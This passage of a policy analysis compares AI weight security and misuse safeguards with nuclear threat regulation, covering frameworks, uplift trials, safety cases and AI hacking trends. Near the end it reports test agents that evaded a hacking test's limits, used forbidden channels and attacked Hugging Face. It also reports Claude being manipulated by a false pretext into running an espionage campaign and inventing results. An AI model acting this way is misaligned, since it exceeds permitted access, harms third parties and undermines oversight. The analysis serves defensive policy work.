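The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends protection roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for more capable models and lists types of control, but does not say how large or well funded an attacker those controls should stop, so outsiders cannot compare its target with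 RAND's levels as they can Google DeepMind's.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models must set a "security goal" that names the attackers their defences are meant to stop. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The goal has to cover insiders, outside attackers other than states, and any other attackers the developer expects. Each developer decides for itself whether to expect an attack by a state and how strong that state would be.

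### Who checks

Outsiders can check much less at an AI company than the NRC can at a power plant. Anthropic's current policy provides for external review of its risk reports, but reading a report is a much weaker test than trying to steal the weights. Developers can also hire security firms to attack their systems, and RAND's benchmarks include this from SL2 upwards, but the company chooses the testers and decides what to publish. Even under the draft SL5 standard, the company's chief security officer or site security manager would approve its secure rooms.

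*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concludes that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Regimes that neglected any of these got less compliance and had more gaps in security. The NRC has all four, while American AI developers mostly have requirements they wrote themselves.

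Mitch and colleagues, who also work at RAND, compare four ways forward. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Approach | Who would check | Security achieved | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards required by law | Government inspectors and penetration testers | High | High |
| Approval to sell AI to the federal government | Outside assessors | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Outside assessors | Medium to low | Low |
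| Voluntary cooperation with government | Nobody, as a rule | Low | Low |

Only the legal standards would cover every high-risk developer, but Congress would have to pass a law to create them. A developer that does not want to sell to the government could ignore the federal approval scheme, and an industry body that set strict rules might lose members.

Voluntary schemes also let attackers turn to the least protected company, as in the game theorists' argument about diverted attackers. Suppose five companies have similarly capable models, and four reach SL4 while the fifth stays at SL2. A state that wants such a model will steal it from the fifth. The other four have protected their own trade secrets but have not kept the capability from that state.

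### Why a specification suits weights

Nobody has enough data to estimate how often thieves steal model weights. RAND found at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither leak is much evidence of how a state would attack a closely guarded model, and state hackers often go undetected for years.

Break-even analysis does not settle the matter either, because the result depends on whose losses count. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Suppose a developer would lose $200 million from a theft and could halve the risk for $50 million a year. The spending is worthwhile for the developer only if thieves would otherwise succeed at least once every two years. If the theft would also cost the public $50 billion, the same spending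 would be worthwhile even if thieves would otherwise succeed only once in 500 years. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little, even if it estimates the risk correctly.

The damage from a theft is also permanent, and running a stolen copy costs a small fraction of what the developer spent on training. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so officials could inspect each company, as the NRC inspects each nuclear power plant. Publishing a description of the attacker that defenses must stop would also give chip makers and builders a shared design target years before anyone needs the finished product.

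### What stands in the way

The biggest objection is that strict security would slow research, because researchers at an AI company need to use the weights constantly. Some of RAND's experts thought that no company could protect its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. A company that adopted the strictest rules alone could fall behind its competitors, and it would gain little if somebody soon released an equally capable model for anyone to download. The SL5 Task Force offers a sensible partial answer, which is to prepare the slow and expensive parts of the security now and restrict daily work only when a model justifies it. The buildings and chips would still cost a great deal, and some companies would pay for protection they never used.

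Insiders are harder to guard against at an AI company than at a nuclear power plant, because an employee with the right access could copy a model alone, whereas a guard who helps attackers into a reactor still needs the attackers. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk. On RAND's scale, a gang has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success with bribery. Rules that require two people for sensitive actions help a lot, because a thief then has to corrupt or deceive both. Vetting helps less, since a private company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to vet employees properly.

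A specification also needs somebody with the authority to set it. If each company chooses which attacker to defend against, its specification is a promise it can revise, as Anthropic did in May 2025. The EU's code goes further, but it still lets the developer decide how strong an attacker to defend against.

Foreign governments are the hardest attackers to plan for. American nuclear plants do not have to defend against foreign enemies, because the armed forces are supposed to handle them. RAND's two most capable classes of attacker consist mostly of foreign governments' operations, but the military does not block foreign hackers from reaching a company's servers. Because the theft happens on the company's own machines, the government cannot simply take responsibility for attacks above a certain size.

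The government could share the work with developers. A regulator could reasonably require developers to meet SL3 at their own expense, since many of its measures are already good practice in other industries. For SL4 and SL5, the government would have to contribute vetting, intelligence and testers who know how foreign agencies operate. RAND expected in 2024 that SL5 would probably need such help. Officials would also have to decide which models were dangerous enough to justify the expense, and RAND's levels give no guidance on that.

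## Preventing AI misuse: defining who must not be helped

People who want to misuse a model can usually open an account, unlike thieves who want its weights, so the developer has to find a handful of dangerous users among millions of honest ones. Suppose customers hold ten million conversations a day, and ten of them are with people planning serious harm. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Guards at a nuclear plant have an easier job because almost anyone who climbs the fence at night is an intruder.

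The harm also happens away from the developer, such as in a bank or a hospital's computer network. The developer rarely finds out whether a user it refused gave up, or whether one it answered went on to attack anybody, so it can't count its failures. Even if a model helps an attacker, police, suppliers or the victim's security staff may still stop the plot. Developers therefore concentrate on uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful act compared with the tools they already have. They describe a type of person and the help a model could give them, whereas a nuclear regulator describes an attacking force.

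### The thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has a High threshold for models that make existing dangers significantly worse and a Critical threshold for models that create a new kind of danger. Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, often labelled CB-1 and CB-2.

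| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model can do | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Enable them to create a known threat | Tightens security, and adds safeguards against misuse before release |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them to get and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Keeps classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, tests of the safeguards and security controls |
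| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human help | Halts development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replace the world-leading specialist whom the team would need for a new weapon | Extends the CB-1 protections to more uses, and tells policymakers about the most worrying routes |
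| OpenAI High, cyber | Anybody | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | As for High above, plus safeguards against the model itself misbehaving when staff use it widely |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Anybody | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack, without human help | Halts development until it has specified good enough safeguards |

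OpenAI and Anthropic describe almost the same person at their lower level of biological risk. OpenAI asks whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Anthropic asks whether it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, though neither quantifies the help.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds do not specify who would be using the model. This makes some sense, because a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself is useful to both amateurs and professionals, whereas making a biological weapon still requires someone who can work in a laboratory. Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks.

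Both companies measure a model's help against what was available at a fixed date. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and for CB-2 Anthropic imagines a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A developer that compared each model with the previous one could always call the change small. If each of four successive models raised a novice's chances by a factor of 1.4, the four together would raise those chances almost fourfold.

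Anthropic describes its stronger attacker in more detail than most AI developers do. The attacker is a team that might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The model would have to replace specialists of whom there are perhaps hundreds, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May, saying the new version would track the danger better. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification. The change may be substantive, since a model that greatly speeds up such a team without replacing a top specialist could have met the old threshold but not the new one.

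The rule for the Critical level in OpenAI's framework is stricter on paper than Anthropic's for CB-2, but it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that it judges adequate. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, and it began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI is now revising the framework and that the new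 monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

At CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make models hard to misuse even for attackers with plenty of money and staff. It says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone, because if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This worry is reasonable, since a user refused by one company can go to another, but without a commitment the recommendation does not bind anybody.

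The thresholds also miss trained scientists who want help with a known weapon, since they are neither novices nor developing a new threat. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory posted the anthrax letters of 2001. The gap mainly affects when a company turns its safeguards on, because once they are running, a classifier that looks at the request can stop a scientist as well as a student.

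### What novices did in a laboratory

Companies have mostly relied on written tests and expert opinion to judge whether a model crosses these thresholds. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment on what people can do in practice. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a virus not known to cause disease.

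Seventy-six of them were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group was taught the methods, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
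| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, counting only people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by one person on the core tasks, which could easily be chance. AI was more useful for growing cells, where the group with AI succeeded about six days sooner. It was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

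Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are compatible with AI hindering novices or more than doubling their chances. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so a modest benefit is more likely than none.

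The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Before it began, the researchers assumed that about 19 per cent of the group without AI and 40 per cent of the group with AI would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

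These results make a threshold written around novices hard to apply. Five people completed the core tasks without AI, so AI does not simply "enable" novices to do something they otherwise could not. It changes how many succeed, and no company has said whether a factor of 1.4 counts as significant. Anthropic had applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. The trial included the Opus 4 series, and its results make it doubtful that those models had crossed the threshold.

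The precaution was still sensible. The results came out almost eight months after the trial began, so a company that waited for them would have left its models unprotected in the meantime. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, because newer models are better and people are learning to use them. No comparable trial of 2026 models had appeared by October 2026.

AI may also help novices least. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike trained researchers, often cannot tell when an answer is wrong or think of the right follow-up question. If so, a company that tests only novices will underestimate how much its model helps someone with a biology degree and a year in a laboratory. A better test would give the same tasks to people at several levels of training.

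### Judging safeguards by the attacker they must stop

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards would stop the people described in that threshold. Anthropic's plans from 2024 had four layers: limits on who gets which kind of access, classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time, slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and a team that responds quickly when someone gets around the other three.

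Engineers in other fields present this kind of evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two forms. The developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm, or, if it is, that the safeguards prevent misuse.

Britain's AI Security Institute published guidance on evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025. It asks developers to first state what outcome the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what they assume about those attackers. Developers then collect evidence that the safeguards are good enough and plan how to keep checking them after release. Nuclear regulators and operators go through similar stages, but under this guidance the developer, not a regulator, decides which attackers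 to plan for.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might argue that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above some limit. Skilled testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer records how much effort this takes. The developer then estimates how many real attackers would have the skill and patience to do the same.

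As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 20 people a year try to cause a disaster, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI and a 3 in 10,000 chance with it. The testers' results suggest that only two of the 20 could get past the safeguards. The developer has promised to add no more than 0.001 expected disasters a year, or one every 1,000 years.

| Situation | People the model helps | Expected disasters a year | Added by the model |
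|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0.0020 | 0 |
| AI without safeguards | 20 | 0.0060 | 0.0040 |
| AI with safeguards | 2 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

The developer keeps its promise as long as the safeguards hold. If somebody publishes an easy way round them, all 20 people can get help until the developer notices and fixes it. If this takes one month, the model adds about 0.0007 expected disasters over the year, which is still within the limit, but three months would add 0.0013 and exceed it. As at a nuclear plant, a slow response can undo the benefit of a strong barrier. The example safety case uses a reaction time of one month, but describes the figure as an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real developer would need.

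The weak points of this argument are the 20 people and their chances of success, which are the kind of attack probability that a design basis threat avoids. A developer could leave them out and promise only a level of effort, such as that no single expert could get round the safeguards in less than 500 hours. Independent testers could check that directly, much as laboratories score attacks on smart cards. Anthropic's policy comes close to this. It recommends that safeguards against the CB-1 attacker be difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent", but gives no number of hours or level of skill. However, nobody can say whether 500 hours is enough without some idea of how determined attackers are.

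Tests of safeguards also cover only the conversations to which the safeguards apply. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's own risk report disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company presumably knew who the contractors were, so the gap was less dangerous than one involving the public. But like the broken camera at Y-12, the gap would not have shown up in a test of how well the classifiers worked.

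Safeguards that stop more attackers usually stop more honest customers too. In August 2026, Anthropic made its Claude Fable 5 model block biology questions about 85 per cent less often, to reduce false alarms. It still barred subjects such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A nuclear plant can raise its fence and inconvenience only its staff, but an AI developer that blocks too much drives away biologists who might use its model to design vaccines. The developer therefore needs a way to compare that loss with the harm that blocking prevents.

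OpenAI has also adopted safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It says these requirements slow releases, and that it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its standards.

### Estimating the damage instead

Other researchers try to calculate how much extra harm an AI system would cause. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, contains nine models of different kinds of cyber attack. Each breaks an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The researchers then estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. They base these estimates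 on an AI system's scores on standard tests, so that they can repeat the calculation for a better system.

The four quantities multiply together, much as threat, vulnerability and consequence do in the risk formula. The figures below are an invented example about gangs that lock small companies' files and demand a ransom.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Plausible range of the increase |
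|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 60 | 1.2 times | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Attacks by each gang in a year | 40 | 60 | 1.5 times | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 6% | 1.2 times | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Loss from a successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 times | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Total loss in a year | $20 million | $47.5 million | 2.4 times | 1.1 to 7.8 |

An attack's chance of success is found by multiplying the chances of success at each step. Suppose a gang gets into a company's network 25 per cent of the time, then takes control of the important computers half the time, and then locks the files before anyone reacts 40 per cent of the time. The whole attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time. If AI raises the first figure to 30 per cent and leaves the others unchanged, the attack succeeds 6 per cent of the time.

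None of the four increases is large, but together they more than double the losses. A developer can also use the calculation to compare safeguards. Removing all the help with getting into networks would reduce the total from $47.5 million to $39.6 million, while bringing the number of attacks by each gang back to 40 would reduce it to $31.7 million. An experiment like the laboratory trial measures only the chance of success, so it would miss most of the increase in this example.

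The last row of the table shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Losses would rise by 10 per cent if every increase were at the bottom of its range, and almost eightfold if every increase were at the top. The SaferAI researchers handle this with Monte Carlo simulation, which uses repeated random draws, as DHS did in its bioterrorism assessment. Most results fall well inside the two extremes, because all four quantities rarely come out high together. This narrower range is reliable only if the errors are independent. If the same experts supplied all four estimates and they overrate AI in general, the true range is wider than the simulation suggests.

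It is also hard to convert a test score into a chance of success. In the laboratory trial, models that did very well on written biology tests gave novices little measurable help. The gap between test scores and real-world results should be smaller for hacking, because the test and the attack both take place on computers, but a test target usually has no security staff watching it, and a real company may. The advantage of SaferAI's approach is that a critic can change an estimate that looks wrong and recalculate the total, which is not possible when the dispute is over whether a developer has misused the word "significantly".

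### Which kinds of misuse suit which method

Fraud and common cybercrime leave records, such as bank refunds, insurance payouts and complaints to the police. Victims often don't report these crimes, so the totals are too low, but a developer can still check whether recorded losses rise after it releases a model.

A threshold based on a type of person is not much use against fraud. Fraudsters need little skill, and they want the same help as honest customers, such as a polite email in good English. The developer has to decide how many honest customers it is willing to inconvenience for each fraud it prevents, which requires estimates of both numbers.

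There are few recorded mass-casualty attacks by individuals or small groups using chemical or biological weapons. The best-known cases of the past few decades are the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and the anthrax letters of 2001. Suppose experts think that between one and 100 people will seriously attempt such an attack in the next ten years, and that each has between a 1 in a million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The highest estimate of the danger is then 100,000 times the lowest. The difference between a model that multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 and one that multiplies it by 2.6 is tiny compared with that range. A trial can estimate the multiplier, but a developer cannot tell from the multiplier alone whether the extra danger is worth accepting.

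Here it is better to specify whom the model must not help and how much effort its safeguards must withstand. These people's requests are specialised, so blocking them affects far fewer customers than blocking everything that might be useful to a fraudster. Like a design basis threat, the specification still contains a judgement about likelihood. Because the company making that judgement also pays for the safeguards, an outside body with access to intelligence should define the attacker, or at least approve the company's definition.

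Serious cyber attacks fall between these cases. Criminals attack ordinary companies often enough for a risk model like SaferAI's to be useful, but nobody has enough examples of hackers shutting down a national power grid to estimate how often it will happen. An AI model that finds unknown flaws in well-defended systems could make both kinds of attack easier. A developer could use estimates to set its everyday limits on hacking requests and a fixed rule for the few abilities that could cause a disaster. It would have to revise the estimates often, because AI systems are getting better at hacking so quickly that year-old success rates may already be too low.

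## How long a description of the attacker stays accurate

A specification stays the same between revisions, while attackers buy better tools and copy methods that have worked for others. How much this matters depends on whether attackers improve faster than the regulator can respond. The NRC's response time has ranged from about a year, for truck bombs, to more than five years, for the rule that followed the attacks of 2001.

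### Drones and nuclear plants

NRC staff use a five-step process to decide whether attackers' tactics have outgrown the design basis threat:

1. They routinely read intelligence reports.
2. They study a new tactic in more depth and report to the commissioners.
3. They ask other intelligence agencies for information.
4. They analyse how attackers could use the tactic against American nuclear sites, and report again.
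5. If the commissioners want to go further, staff collect the views of interested parties, and the commissioners decide whether to add the tactic.

NRC staff began to evaluate small drones in 2017 and stopped after the fourth step. The agency's *Executive Summary for "Technical Analysis of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles"*, released on 30 October 2019, gives two reasons. The staff had found no serious weakness at power reactors or the most sensitive fuel plants that attackers could exploit with drones to release radiation or steal nuclear material. They also concluded that a drone's camera would reveal no more than the knowledgeable insider already assumed in the design basis threat could.

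Neither reason depends on how likely a drone attack is, so a lack of attacks since then does not show that the decision was right. The finding about weaknesses depends partly on what drones could carry at the time. The full analysis is classified, so outsiders cannot tell what size of drone the staff considered. Edwin Lyman, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones*, called the decision irresponsible and out of step with the Department of Energy.

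Since then, soldiers in Ukraine have made cheap explosive drones an everyday weapon. When the NRC wrote its fact sheet on drones, guards at American plants still had no authority to shoot them down. In late 2019 the industry began working with federal agencies to restrict flights over certain plants, which keeps away hobbyists but not attackers. In January 2025 Louisiana's governor told Donald Trump about suspicious drones near the River Bend plant, according to DroneLife. Such sightings are weak evidence of a threat, since a hobbyist's drone looks much like a spy's from the ground. In *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a later set of NRC slides, Bowers wrote that the agency knew of no specific, credible drone threat to American plants but kept checking for weaknesses as drones improved.

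According to the Arms Control Association's *NRC Will Not Require Drone Defenses*, the NRC studied drones for about two years before deciding to change nothing. If it had added drones to the design basis threat, the plants would then have needed further time to comply.

### How fast AI models are getting better at hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares AI models with human experts on self-contained hacking tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them. It uses each model's results to calculate how long a task can take an expert before the model's success rate drops below 80 per cent. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

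In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. It revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. The table shows how much the length would grow at each rate during the time that nuclear authorities take.

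| Period | Months | Growth if the length doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest review interval that the IAEA suggests | 12 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Longest review interval that the IAEA suggests | 18 | 4.8 times | 14 times |
| The NRC's study of drones | About 24 | 8 times | 34 times |

Growth of 34 times would turn 16 minutes into about nine hours. AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and it has few human timings for those. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a length. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and AISI got 4.2 months from separate data on software engineering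 collected by METR, a research non-profit.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Completing the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, so attackers' tools can improve noticeably without a new product launch. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

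The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberate way in. On 1 December 2026 it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours and $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, perhaps for the fastest run.

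AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection but no security staff, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. But AISI expects that a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

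Most attackers cannot get these models without safeguards, but they can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards themselves. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open models as good as Astra during 2027.

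### An espionage campaign run mostly by an AI system

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The operators persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

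Some security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's role and played down the human one, and a few suspected a marketing motive, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Anthropic's report contains no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that other companies could use to check the account. The company told CyberScoop that it could not reveal all its evidence that the group was Chinese.

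The doubts are reasonable, since only Anthropic has the full record of what Claude did, and it benefits if people think its models are powerful and its security team is alert. But the report also includes unflattering details. Most of the attacks apparently failed, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims. AISI's later tests make the general claim more believable, though they used newer models.

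If Anthropic's percentages are right, each person in the group did the work of five to ten people. A gang of ten, which RAND places in its third class of attacker, could then do the work of 50 to 100 people, and RAND's fourth class has 100 people. This estimate is probably too high, because some of Claude's work was wasted. Attackers in the fourth class also have state powers that no model provides.

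The effect on RAND's scores would be uneven. With a good AI model, a lone professional may become much better at finding unknown software flaws, which RAND scored at 2 out of 5 for such a person, but no better at storming a building. A regulator who uses these classes should therefore rescore each method separately instead of moving every attacker up a class. The budgets also need revising, because once a model that good is available without safeguards, RAND's amateur with $1,000 could pay for five runs like those against Zero Energy, at $168 each.

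RAND's list of methods should last longer than its scores. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports that Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said AI had let attackers find and use old weaknesses at a new scale and pace but had not led to new kinds of attack.

### An attacker that was not on the list

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were trying to find a way past a hacking test. They communicated through channels they were not allowed to use, got access to the internet, and entered other companies' systems. METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

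A monitoring tool warned OpenAI about suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Guards at the Y-12 uranium plant had similarly dismissed alarms that worked. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude also breached outside systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

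RAND's classes don't include an attacker like this, because they describe people with budgets and employers. Officials following the IAEA's procedure might also have left out the agents, because it lets them drop capable groups that have no motive, and OpenAI had no reason to attack Hugging Face. The American nuclear rule is better in this respect because it does not depend on who sent the attackers. A company that had prepared for several hundred skilled intruders working at once would not have needed to foresee that they might come from someone else's test.

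For OpenAI, the agents were more like insiders, since they started on its own computers. But vetting and the fear of prison, two of the usual precautions against insiders, do not work on software. Developers can still stop a test when an alarm sounds and limit what an agent can reach, as the draft SL5 standard does by confining AI research experiments to an isolated network. A developer's description of the attacker should therefore include many copies of its own best model, working together with their safeguards turned off.

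### Keeping a specification current

Regular reviews, like those the IAEA recommends, make somebody look at the threat even when there has been no attack. For AI hacking, a yearly review is too slow on its own, because task length could grow almost sixfold in a year. AI developers can revise their own policies much faster, as Anthropic did in May and July 2026, but nobody else has to agree to the changes. A regulator could combine speed with outside control by keeping the detailed figures out of the rule, as the NRC does.

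A regulator can also commit to reviewing the specification whenever a test shows that attackers' tools have passed a set level of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic already use similar thresholds for their own models, but attackers may use any developer's models. If a closed model passes the level, defenders may have four to seven months before an open model does. They would have less warning of attackers who use a closed model directly, as the group that tricked Claude did.

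A trigger's reliability depends on the test used to check it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that letting a model use more computing power changes both its measured ability and the apparent pace of progress. A developer could therefore stay below a trigger by testing with little computing power, unless the rule fixed the amount. Hard tests also take a long time to build. If Zero Energy had been a trigger, it would have gone off the first time AISI used it, with no earlier result as a warning.

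Another option is to leave a margin by specifying a stronger attacker than any seen so far. If revising the description takes a year and attackers' abilities grow sixfold in that year, the margin has to cover a sixfold increase. Nobody knows how large that margin should be for hacking, because a model that can do tasks six times as long is not necessarily six times as likely to break in. A margin also helps only against larger attacks of the same kind. A plant with twice as many guards is better prepared for a larger assault but not necessarily for a drone.

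Officials could instead specify how much effort the defences must withstand, as the Common Criteria do for smart cards. Hours of expert work are a poor unit if a model can do the same work for a few dollars. A rule could require that testers using the best model available on the day cannot get in for less than, say, $50,000. Zero Energy would have failed this test, because the models typically broke in for a few hundred dollars at most. The rule would become stricter as models improved, without anyone rewriting it. But a company could pass in January and fail in June without changing anything, which would make its security costs hard to plan. The test would also miss bribery and theft by employees.

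Haigh's advice to companies depends less on knowing the attacker. He recommends taking systems off the internet that don't need to be there, fixing flaws within hours instead of days, and preparing to isolate and restore whatever attackers damage. These measures help against criminals, spies and runaway agents, much as capabilities-based planners would want.

### How a likelihood estimate ages

Haigh also told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Both a specification and an estimate of likelihood become inaccurate when attackers become more skilled, but the estimate also becomes inaccurate when more attackers appear or they choose different targets.

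If a defence stops the specified attacker 95 per cent of the time and four such attackers try each year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19 per cent. If cheap AI tools double the number of attackers to eight, the chance rises to 34 per cent. The specification is still accurate because no single attacker has become stronger, and the site still passes the same tests. The 19 per cent estimate is now much too low, but an analyst who counts attempts can see why and correct it. If the tools also make each attacker stronger, cutting the defence's success rate to 90 per cent, the chance rises to 57 per cent and the specification is out of date too.

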